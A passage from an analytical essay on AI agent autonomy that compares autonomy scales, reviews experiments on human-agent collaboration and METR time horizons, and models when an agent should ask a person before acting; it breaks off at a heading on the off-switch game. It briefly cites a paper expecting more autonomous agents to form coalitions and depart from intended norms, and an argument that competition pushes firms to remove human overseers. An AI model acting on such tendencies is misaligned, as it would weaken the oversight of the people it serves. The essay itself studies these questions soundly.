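| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 | 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | None, as it contains no model | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4 | A.3 | A.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | 5, if it counted as an AI agent | 4 | Low, but no exact match |
| Trumpler and colleagues, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The script ranks highest on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but doesn't qualify for Mitchell's. Requiring approval for every step changes the rating a lot on four of the scales but not at all on Mitchell's. Saying that one system is more autonomous than another therefore means little without naming the scale.

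The scales' designers recognize the problem. Mitchell and colleagues call levels "one way of categorizing" and separately list other features of agents, such as adaptability and the range of things they can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, like Lassiter and Bent, treat autonomy as one of several dimensions. Feng and colleagues use a single scale but define autonomy narrowly, excluding capability and action scope. Safin and Balta add a second scale for action scope.

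These replies deal well with the confusion between autonomy and other properties, but autonomy also has several parts. Suppose the invoice agent never consults anyone, and a clerk can take over any case at any moment. The agent's lack of consultation puts it at Feng's level 5, where the user has only an off-switch, but the clerk's ability to take over puts it at level 2. Safin and Balta, who adapted their levels from Feng's, describe the level 5 user as someone who "monitors and can intervene". Two companies could both report a level 5 agent even if staff at only one of them can stop a single bad payment without shutting down the whole system.

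Adding dimensions to a model of automation doesn't guarantee that it will better predict how people and machines work together. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The results probably depend on more than how people process information, which these models are based on. This criticism applies equally to the four stages and the ten levels.

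For internal use, a company can skip the overall level and describe each kind of action separately. The head of accounts might record that the agent searches archives without approval, accepts substitute goods only after the ordering department agrees, and releases payments of up to €5,000 that a clerk can cancel until the bank's cut-off time. Safin and Balta already distinguish between steps, treating a mandatory pause for review as lowering autonomy at that step while the rest of the process can run at a higher level.

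## The claim that more autonomy brings more benefit, and how it has been tested

A record of each action the invoice agent may take shows the head of accounts how much autonomy it has, but not whether she should give it more. Many people who build and sell agents assume that she should. This is the benefit assumption, the idea that a system with more autonomy yields more benefit, other things being equal.

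The "other things" are the system's capability, its action scope, its authority and the work it gets. Let B(a) be the net benefit of a system with autonomy a:

B(a) = value of the work − cost of human time − cost of errors

The assumption is then that more autonomy always brings more benefit, or B(a₂) > B(a₁) whenever a₂ > a₁, for the same model, tools, permissions and tasks. One well-documented exception refutes this strict form. People more often believe a looser form, that more autonomy usually brings more benefit. If a company installs a better model, stops checking its work and saves money, the result supports neither form, because the better model may account for the whole saving.

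### Where the assumption appears

Few authors state outright that more autonomy brings more benefit, but Trumpler and colleagues observe that the literature on agentic AI often implicitly links autonomy with efficiency and better decisions. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) note in *Collaborative Gym* that most research on language-model agents aims at full autonomy. According to Feng and colleagues, current benchmarks likewise focus on how accurately an agent completes a task by itself, so they give little credit for asking the user a good question.

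OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, which the company wants to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition makes autonomy part of the goal, but doesn't claim that autonomy causes the performance. Mitchell and colleagues describe faster completion of more tasks as a common selling point for agents. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book on the danger of human extinction from AI, but its page *Aren't AIs just tools?* acknowledges that laboratories are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

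### The argument in five premises

The case for the assumption can be rebuilt like this:

1. Human time is the scarce input. Agents can work all night, but an accounts department has only so many clerks.
2. Each decision that people hand over to the system saves some of that time.
3. The system does the task about as well without a person as with one.
4. Its errors are small, and someone can correct them later.
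5. Nothing else of value disappears along with the human involvement.

If all five premises are true, each increase in autonomy saves time and has almost no downside. The first two imply that time is saved, and the other three rule out a loss that would cancel that gain.

Suppose a clerk spends five minutes approving each of the 60 exceptions that the agent settles in a month. Dropping the approvals saves five hours, or €200 if an hour of the clerk's time costs €40. The company loses the same amount each time the agent pays for four chairs that never arrived. If the approvals prevented more than one such mistake a month, dropping them loses money. The first two premises are true in this example, but whether the company saves money still depends on the third and fourth.

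The third premise is doubtful for difficult work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) analysed records of agents working on many benchmarks and found that success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, where agents do best. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a materials science system in which one agent proposes equations for how a material behaves and a second agent inspects them. Without inspection, about one in ten proposals from Claude Opus 4.7 was physically invalid. The designers, who call autonomy "not a value in itself", therefore fixed the order of the agents' steps in advance and hard-coded numerical tests, rather than letting the first agent decide whether it needed checking. Their system shows that an agent's autonomy can be reduced without adding a person.

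The fifth premise is easy to overlook because error rates don't measure what is lost when it is false. Feng and colleagues mention skill as one reason to keep users involved, because someone learning a language gets little practice if an agent produces the whole translation. They also think that leaving the user out of high-stakes work can make it unclear who is accountable.

### Competition between tools and agents

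In a safety proposal, Holden Karnofsky distinguished two things software can do after calculating the best action. A tool displays the result for a person to consider, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. Gwern Branwen responded in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that competition will push people towards autonomous systems anyway.

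Branwen's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If people account for a share h of the total time, making everything else infinitely fast speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/h. His example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay. However fast the program gets, the two together can never be more than twice as fast as they are now. A firm that removes the overseer doesn't have this limit. As the program gets faster, the overseer causes a larger share of the remaining delay, so the incentive to remove the overseer grows.

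This applies where speed is valuable. If the invoice agent works for five minutes and then waits 55 minutes for a clerk's approval, removing the approval makes it 12 times as fast. But the company has perhaps 30 days to pay, so finishing 55 minutes sooner is worth almost nothing, and the only saving that matters is the time the clerk would have spent working on the approval.

People can also make the result worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for autonomy, though, because its rules are fixed and the program needs no private information from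 its human partner about what counts as winning. The invoice agent, by contrast, needed the ordering department to tell it whether successor chairs were acceptable.

The essay also offers what Branwen calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it is a tool. It therefore has every option a tool has and some more, and adding options can't make the best one worse. Branwen adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

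The proof is sound for an agent that chooses well, but it supports giving the agent more options, which is different from reducing human involvement. An agent that may consult a clerk has every option of one that may not, plus the option to ask, so by the same reasoning it can do at least as well.

Another argument in the essay is that systems that choose their own data, experiments and amount of computation can outperform systems that learn from a fixed collection. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games of Go, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. This gain came from letting a program explore, but it did so inside a game, where nobody had to give up supervision of anything that mattered.

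The economic argument is better as a prediction than as a recommendation. A trading firm may have to drop its overseers because its rivals have, even if all of them would be better off keeping theirs. Branwen himself cites Knight Capital, whose trading software lost enormous sums in 2012 before staff could stop it, as the kind of failure to expect when competition keeps firms from having many humans in the loop. He also says that factors such as regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, and he expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse".

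### The comparison with employees

Research on human organisations has found that tight control makes behaviour more uniform, while autonomy increases motivation, problem solving, adaptation to local conditions and coordination without a central planner. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) draw on this research in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They believe that AI agents with more autonomy will similarly be better at developing new strategies.

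Part of this carries over to AI agents. The agent that reads the delivery note has more information about the chairs than a manager who wrote a general rule last year, so it makes sense to let it adapt. The part about motivation is much weaker. An employee may work harder for a boss who trusts her, but there is no comparable reason to expect a language model to search the archive more thoroughly because a clerk has stopped checking the results. Lee and colleagues also expect more autonomous agents to be better at forming coalitions and departing from intended norms, which an accounts department is unlikely to consider a benefit. Their paper proposes a research programme and doesn't test the comparison.

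### Arguments against the assumption

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues attacked the assumption well before language-model agents existed. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) rejects these beliefs:

1. Autonomy is a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
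5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. Machines with more autonomy simply replace human ability or multiply it.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The seventh is the most extreme form of the benefit assumption. The sixth matters more for everyday decisions because it challenges the premise that each hand-over saves time. When a machine takes over a task, the work left for people changes. A clerk who no longer searches the mail archive may now have to find out why the agent reported four chairs missing, which can take longer than the search did. The time saved by a hand-over should therefore be measured rather than inferred from the number of tasks people have stopped doing.

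Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified 14 values at stake, and considered what happens to each as autonomy rises. For five of the values they found effects in both directions:

| Value | What more autonomy may add | What it may cost |
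|---|---|---|
| Assistiveness | Help with more tasks and less guidance from the user | Lost jobs, over-reliance |
| Efficiency | More kinds of task completed, if the system is accurate | Time spent tracing and fixing chains of errors |
| Equity | Support that helps keep employees in work | Replacement of workers |
| Relevance | Useful material from beyond the sources the user chose | Stronger prejudices and echo chambers |
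| Sustainability | New approaches to environmental problems | Carbon emissions and water use |

Mitchell and colleagues marked the other nine values as areas where risk rises with autonomy. At the lowest level, an inaccurate model may only print a wrong sentence, but when it controls several steps, one mistake feeds into the next. Inconsistency accumulates in the same way. Privacy, security and safety suffer because an agent connected to more systems can leak or damage more, with less chance of a person stopping it. Flexibility also adds risk, since an agent that can make purchases from someone's bank account can also drain it. False information can spread further, and misplaced trust makes the other harms worse. The last value is humanlikeness, though they acknowledge that the most basic systems already carry its risks.

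"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, while semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews prepared for war until people compared the different warning systems and discovered the error.

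This analysis is a useful checklist, but it can't show whether more autonomy brings more benefit. It lists nine values with rising risk and five with mixed effects, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure the size of these effects, and benefits could rise faster than risks. Several of the harms also come from action scope, since an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however little anyone supervises the agent. In discussing accuracy, they make a more modest version of the benefit assumption that is easier to defend, which is that autonomy adds useful functionality when the system responds accurately and serves the intended goals.

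Feng and colleagues don't recommend a particular level of autonomy. If developers can choose autonomy separately from capability, greater capability alone isn't a reason to supervise a model less. The right amount of autonomy for the invoice agent could even fall after an update if the company uses the better model to handle riskier disputes.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test varies autonomy and keeps everything else the same, including the model, tools, tasks and time limit. It must also count human time and errors, or it measures only part of the benefit. Lassiter and Bent report that most autonomy evaluations instead rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do but not whether it would have done better with help.

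*Human Tool* (2026) has a suitable design for testing whether more autonomy brings more benefit. It compared two versions of a system that differed only in whether they could call on a human as one of their tools. Both versions used GPT-4o with the same settings, interface, memory, other tools, and limits on time and turns.

An experiment meant to test autonomy can vary something else instead. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compared an agent's performance on the same 12 tasks under "high autonomy" and "low autonomy". The agent passed 24 of 49 checkpoints with high autonomy and 34 with low autonomy, at a similar cost. However, "high autonomy" meant a short, vague instruction, while "low autonomy" meant an instruction that specified file paths and formats. The experiment therefore shows that clear instructions help. It is not strong evidence against autonomy,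 because an agent could follow clear instructions without any human involvement after it starts.

Comparing different models doesn't solve the problem either. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) placed a model and a human in a maze, each controlling one figure, with the goal of getting either figure to a target in as few turns as possible. Models that did better alone also involved the human more selectively, depending on whose route was better. Two models might ask for help equally often, one because the human is closer to the target and the other because it can't find its own way, so asking less is only sometimes a sign of good judgement.

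### A simulated supply chain

Trumpler and colleagues tested the assumption with the beer distribution game, in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep costs low without knowing future demand. Each firm starts with 16 units. Holding a unit costs €1, and failing to deliver one on time costs €2. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take at least two more to arrive. Small changes in customer demand tend to become large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

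An agent managed each of the four firms for ten weeks. The researchers varied one firm's instructions across their five levels of autonomy and kept the other three firms at the middle level. They did twelve runs for each level at each firm, 240 in total. They then compared the firm's costs with its autonomy score, which combines how many tasks an agent generates itself with how rarely it consults the user.

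| Firm | Mean cost | Change in cost for each 0.1 rise in the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€19.56 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21.11 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6.00 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€6.85 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this steep if autonomy and cost were unrelated. Higher autonomy went with lower costs for the two firms nearest the source and higher costs for the two nearest the customer. Only the distributor's and retailer's results meet the usual threshold of 0.05. When all four firms were analysed together, the effect also changed along the chain (p = 0.015). Trumpler and colleagues suggest that firms further up the chain face more uncertainty, so planning ahead helps them more, while firms close to the customer benefit from human restraint.

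If this is right, the strict form of the benefit assumption is false, since more autonomy raised the retailer's costs. But the evidence is weak. A cautious correction for four separate tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither of the two results would meet it. The comparison also uses the score each agent ended up with, not the instruction it received, so the cause may run the other way, with agents consulting more often when they are doing badly. None of the agents played the game very well. They were told to keep a service level of at least 95%, and the retailer's average was 29%.

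The most serious limitation is that the simulated user was a function that approved every request. Trumpler and colleagues chose this design so that the user's answers would not influence the agents' actions. It also rules out human restraint as an explanation for the retailer's results. The experiment can show whether agents with different instructions behave differently, but not what a company loses when an agent stops consulting a knowledgeable person.

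### The same agent with and without a partner

In a study by Shao and colleagues, the human partner had something to contribute. They built a fully autonomous agent, then a second version that could also send messages to a human and wait for replies. A third version added a planning step, in which the agent decided whether to act, send a message or do nothing. The tasks were planning a trip, writing a paper's review of related research, and analysing tables of data.

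In the first experiment, a language model played the human and had hidden information about each task, such as preferences for the trip. The results for GPT-4o show a trade-off. "Delivered" is the share of tasks that produced a result within 30 steps, and "quality" is the average score of those results, from 0 to 1. The last column is the product of the two, so an undelivered task counts as zero.

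| Task | Version | Delivered | Quality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Autonomous | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| | Collaborative, with planning | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.490 |
| Related research | Autonomous | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.560 |
| | Collaborative, with planning | 97.0% | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Data analysis | Autonomous | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.404 |
| | Collaborative, with planning | 89.1% | 0.434 | 0.387 |

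The collaborative version produced better results on all three tasks when it finished. On two of them, it failed to finish so much more often that the autonomous version did slightly better overall. The failures came largely from ignored messages and repeated actions. Working with a person uses up the agent's steps as well as the person's time, a drawback of collaboration that premise 2 leaves out.

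In a second experiment, 99 real people completed 150 tasks with the collaborative GPT-4o agent, 50 of each kind, and every task produced a result. Participants preferred that result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related research. The lowest figure has a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 79%, so even it is probably above the 50% expected by chance.

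These are the clearest results from real users against the assumption that more autonomy brings more benefit, but the comparison favours collaboration in two ways. People may prefer a travel plan because they helped to make it. The autonomous agent also worked only from the initial request, while participants could add their wishes along the way. The win rate doesn't account for the time this took. Someone planning a holiday may be glad to spend half an hour improving it, but a clerk with 100 exceptions to handle might prefer a slightly worse result that takes none of her time.

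A larger successor from 2026 also lets the human take different amounts of initiative. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, adapted 397 tasks from existing benchmarks and ran five models on them, first alone and then as equal partners of a simulated human. The share of tasks solved rose by 8.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-4.1 they added a setting in which the human volunteers relevant information at a fixed point. They used only coding and research tasks for this comparison, because there the agent has the task description from the start and can make a reasonable attempt alone:

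| Tasks solved by GPT-4.1 | Agent alone | Equal partners | Human volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

More human initiative did not guarantee a better result on any given task, though the averages don't show this. When the human volunteered information, the pair solved 27 tasks that it had failed under equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved. In research, it gained 8 tasks and lost 7, for a net gain of one.

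An available human improves the outcome only if the agent can use the help. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't do much with the help it received and gained nothing from a human partner. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the research tasks with or without a partner, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the agent finishing its proposals early and hardly involving the human. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with a partner on airline bookings.

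Two features of the benchmark make human participation look better than it might in practice. First, Wu and colleagues adapted the tasks so that participation would matter, for instance by giving the human information that the agent lacked. Second, GPT-4.1 played the human and judged the results, and in the table above it was also the agent. The safety result also depends partly on how safety was defined. On 35 tasks with protected actions, partnership raised the safety rate by an average of 26.9 points, but a task counted as safe only if the agent took no protected action without approval. An agent with nobody to ask for approval could therefore pass only by avoiding those actions.

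Human help can improve an agent's results much more when the person decides when to step in than when the agent has to ask. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents in professional software and compared full autonomy with these two kinds of help in a programming environment. When people could take over whenever they saw a problem, the success rate of the weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, on tasks at the second level of difficulty rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5. When the agents had to ask for help, they rarely did, and the gains were small. Part of the improvement from takeovers came from the person doing some of the task. But the small gains when agents had to ask show the gap in Branwen's proof, because the agents had an extra option and mostly failed to use it.

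In the experiments by Shao, Wu and their colleagues, the human had relevant knowledge, and human involvement usually improved the results. The user in the supply-chain simulation had no such knowledge. Involvement seems to help mostly by adding information. This fits the chair invoice example, where the agent needed one fact from the ordering department and gained nothing from having a clerk approve its archive searches. All of these tests used simulated humans, modest samples or both, and the models in the largest comparisons are well behind those available in late 2026. Better models may need less help, but they still won't know preferences that nobody has recorded.

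### Less direct evidence

A large body of older research is more favourable to autonomy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Together they tended to do worse than the better one alone when that was the AI, and better when it was the human. Combining them also worked less well for making decisions than for creating something.

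This supports leaving some decisions entirely to a machine and others entirely to a person. Many of the experiments gave people a recommendation and let them make the final choice, which is different from having an agent carry out a task and ask questions along the way. Shao and colleagues also used a different standard, comparing a person and an agent working together with the agent alone. A pair can beat the agent and still do worse than an expert working alone.

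*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) compared agents working alone with 20 experts who could use agents as assistants, on office tasks involving many files. The experts did significantly better at every level of difficulty, and their results hardly declined on the harder tasks. They could do as much of the work themselves as they liked, so the result is better evidence of the value of expertise than of how much autonomy an agent should have.

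## When asking is worth more than acting alone

In those experiments, a human partner helped most when they knew something the agent didn't. But answering an agent's questions takes time, so the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. More autonomy therefore lowers the benefit when the agent's errors from acting alone do more harm than asking would. A company can estimate, at least roughly, whether that is true of a particular decision.

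### A threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early method for deciding when to ask. LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's e-mail and calendar system, estimated the probability that a user opening a message wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question (G). Acting (A) can be right or wrong, and so can not acting (¬A), which makes four outcomes, each with a utility u:

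EU(act) = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

EU(don't act) = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the program should act:

p* = harm / (harm + gain)

The gain is u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), or how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants the action. The harm is u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G), or how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't want it. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 90%.

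Asking adds a third option with its own two utilities. Suppose the invoice agent knows that the supplier sent four successor chairs, but not whether the company accepts them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes might look like this:

| | Company accepts the chairs | Company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the invoice in the queue | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ask the ordering department | 0.95 | 0.85 |

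If the agent can't ask, the harm is 0.9 and the gain 0.4, so it should pay the invoice when the probability of acceptance is above 69%. If it can ask, it should leave the invoice unpaid below 12.5%, ask between 12.5% and about 94%, and pay without asking only above that. Being able to ask easily raises the threshold for acting alone from 69% to about 94%, even though the agent is no less capable.

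Horvitz points out that these thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading, based on measurements of how long people spent on messages of different lengths. An invoice agent could similarly save its questions for the end of the afternoon. Each question would then disrupt the user less, so it would be worth asking more of them.

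The method needs a trustworthy probability. LookOut got its probabilities from a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. An agent built on a language model often has no comparable figure unless its developers add one. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without assigning utilities. A €5,000 payment limit is a similar shortcut, since people can choose the point where the agent must stop and ask without calculating it.

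### What a review is worth

Horvitz's threshold concerns what the user wants, but an agent can also understand the goal perfectly and still get the facts wrong. A simple model covers errors of both kinds. Its figures are illustrative. Let

- p be the probability that the agent's decision is right,
- B the benefit of a right decision,
- L the loss from a wrong one,
- c the cost of having a person review the decision, and
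- d the share of errors that the review catches.

If the agent acts alone, the company can expect pB − (1 − p)L. If the agent asks first, the company pays for the review but suffers only the errors that the reviewer misses, so it can expect pB − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is better when

(1 − p)dL > c.

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time, a right decision is worth €10, and a review costs €2, which pays for three minutes of a clerk's time at €40 an hour. The clerk catches 90% of errors. The result then depends on the size of the loss:

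| | Error costs €500 | Error costs €50 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | −€0.20 | €8.80 |
| Asking first | €6.80 | €7.70 |

If an error costs €500, the agent loses money on average when it acts alone but is worthwhile when it asks. At €50, the review costs more than it saves. Acting alone and asking are equally good when an error costs about €111.

Under the same condition, how reliable an agent must be before a review stops paying for itself depends on how much an error costs. The threshold is about 95.6% for errors of €50 and about 99.6% for errors of €500. An agent that is right 98% of the time is therefore reliable enough to work alone when an error costs €50, but not when it costs €500.

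The calculation assumes that the clerk never rejects correct decisions. If she stops 5% of them, asking costs another €0.49, which doesn't change either result. The share of errors she catches matters more. With losses of €500, the review pays for itself only if she catches more than 20% of the errors, and clerks who approve dozens of payments a day can fall well short of 90%.

Asking about every decision is also rarely the best policy. An agent that is right 98% of the time on 100 exceptions might be right 99.5% of the time on 90 of them and 84.5% of the time on the other ten. If each error costs €50, reviewing all 100 costs the company €110 more than it saves, while reviewing only the ten doubtful ones leaves it about €50 better off than reviewing none. This requires an agent that can tell which cases are doubtful. The agents in *ProSoftArena* rarely asked for help, which suggests that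 developers can't assume an agent has this ability.

### Errors over many steps

Even a good agent may get more than 2% of long tasks wrong, because a 1% error rate per step is already too high. If errors are independent, an agent with that rate gets all 50 steps of a task right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). To get the whole task right 98% of the time, it would need to be right 99.96% of the time on each step.

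This arithmetic underestimates how often an agent that corrects itself succeeds. A failed archive search, for instance, does no damage if the agent tries again. If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.8%, and the agent completes 50 steps successfully about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, attributes the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

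Self-correction can fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which asking language models to reconsider their answers sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. In other experiments it cites, early errors made later ones more likely in models that answer immediately, but the accuracy of the model Qwen3 stayed relatively stable over 100 turns when it reasoned at length before answering.

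Errors also cluster by task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar finding for METR's data as a whole. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's attempts at the same task had the same result, compared with the expected 60% or so if the attempts had been independent.

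The best remedy depends on whether the errors cluster. If the invoice agent fails at random, a second attempt or a vote among several copies will catch many of its errors. If it fails on every invoice with substitute goods, all the copies will probably give the same wrong answer, and the company does better to send those invoices to a person.

A check is worth most when an agent is most likely to go wrong, so it helps to know when that is. According to Zhao, the philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that agents have a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human, like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Ord later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the rate rises for agents making production decisions, and advises companies to expect less from long tasks than a constant rate would predict.

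Zhao proves that the usual success curves can't settle the question. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent will complete about 49% of one-hour tasks and 46% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first only because the agent has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks. Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Using these, Zhao finds some evidence against a falling or constant rate for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the answer depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. For now, a company that wants to know where its agent goes wrong has to test the agent on its own cases.

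### How far reliability trails capability

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the length of task an agent can handle. METR pays professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human completion time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. Both are measured in human completion time, not in how long an agent can work unattended.

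*The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, has a horizon of about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and just over one hour. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% thus shortened the newer model's horizon by a factor of about 14, compared with less than three for the older one. METR has since corrected a mistake in its method, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a revised estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

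These horizons are little help in judging whether an agent can work alone when errors are expensive. An agent whose errors cost €500 had to be right 99.6% of the time in the invoice example. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR has responded to requests for a 99% horizon by saying that measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the same of horizons at higher reliability.

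Extending the published curves to 99% success supports METR's caution. The curve through each model's two figures gives about two minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about nine seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is far more capable, so it is unlikely to be less reliable on short tasks. More likely, a curve that describes success on long tasks poorly predicts how often an agent fails at easy ones.

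The newest models also exceed the range that METR can measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, found that the growth rate barely depends on how METR treats its human completion times, but a plausible systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

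METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

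Settling an invoice is easier than designing an evaluation, but it can also require judgement, such as deciding whether a €200 claim is worth annoying a supplier. METR's original tasks are well specified, need no knowledge of a particular company and have results that a computer can score. An accounts department therefore has to estimate its own p by comparing the agent's decisions on past invoices with the correct ones, rather than reading it off the chart.

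### Losses that are rare, large or irreversible

Past invoices are a good guide to errors common enough to count, but a poor guide to rare disasters. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the value of automation as benefits minus costs. They argue that the benefits accumulate gradually over many successes, while the costs can come all at once and be hard to reverse, as when an agent deletes a company's production database. In their example, if a tax agent only retrieves records to estimate revenue, a mistake results in a wrong answer, but the same mistake can lead to a penalty if the agent also corrects the accounts and files the return.

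In principle, the inequality for asking covers such cases because L can be any size, but p is hard to estimate. Suppose the head of accounts considers letting the agent change suppliers' bank details, and a wrong change would send €100,000 to a fraudster. If a review costs €2 and catches 90% of errors, the agent should act alone only if it makes fewer than one such error in 45,000 changes. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a test with no errors in n cases rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 3/n. The company would therefore need about 135,000 changes without an error. At 100 changes a month, that would take more than 110 years, so no realistic test could justify dropping the review.

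An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A clerk who misreads a rule gets her own invoices wrong, but an agent that makes the same mistake may repeat it on every invoice until someone notices. Two systems with the same average loss can therefore have very different worst months, and a small company may not survive a very bad month even if it could afford the average loss.

Ang and colleagues note that a single conspicuous failure can put users off a system far more than its probability would justify, and that people generally weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They conclude that higher average reliability won't win over users while a catastrophe remains plausible. They may well be right about users, but the same reaction can lead a company to supervise harmless work, such as archive searches, too closely because an agent elsewhere deleted a database.

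A company can also limit the damage from an agent's errors instead of having the agent ask more often. Ang and colleagues want the systems around the agent to do this. Isolation keeps a failure from spreading, and versioning and rollback let someone restore an earlier state. An agent can also test a plan on a copy of the data before touching the real records.

This can make acting alone better than asking. Suppose the company holds each payment overnight, and an automatic check catches 90% of the €500 errors before the money leaves. Undoing a caught error costs €20. The average error now costs 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = €68, which is below the €111 at which a review starts to pay. Acting alone yields about €8.40 and asking about €7.70. The overnight delay makes more autonomy worthwhile even though the agent hasn't improved. It doesn't help with actions that nobody can take back, such as sending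 an angry message to a supplier.

### The off-switch game

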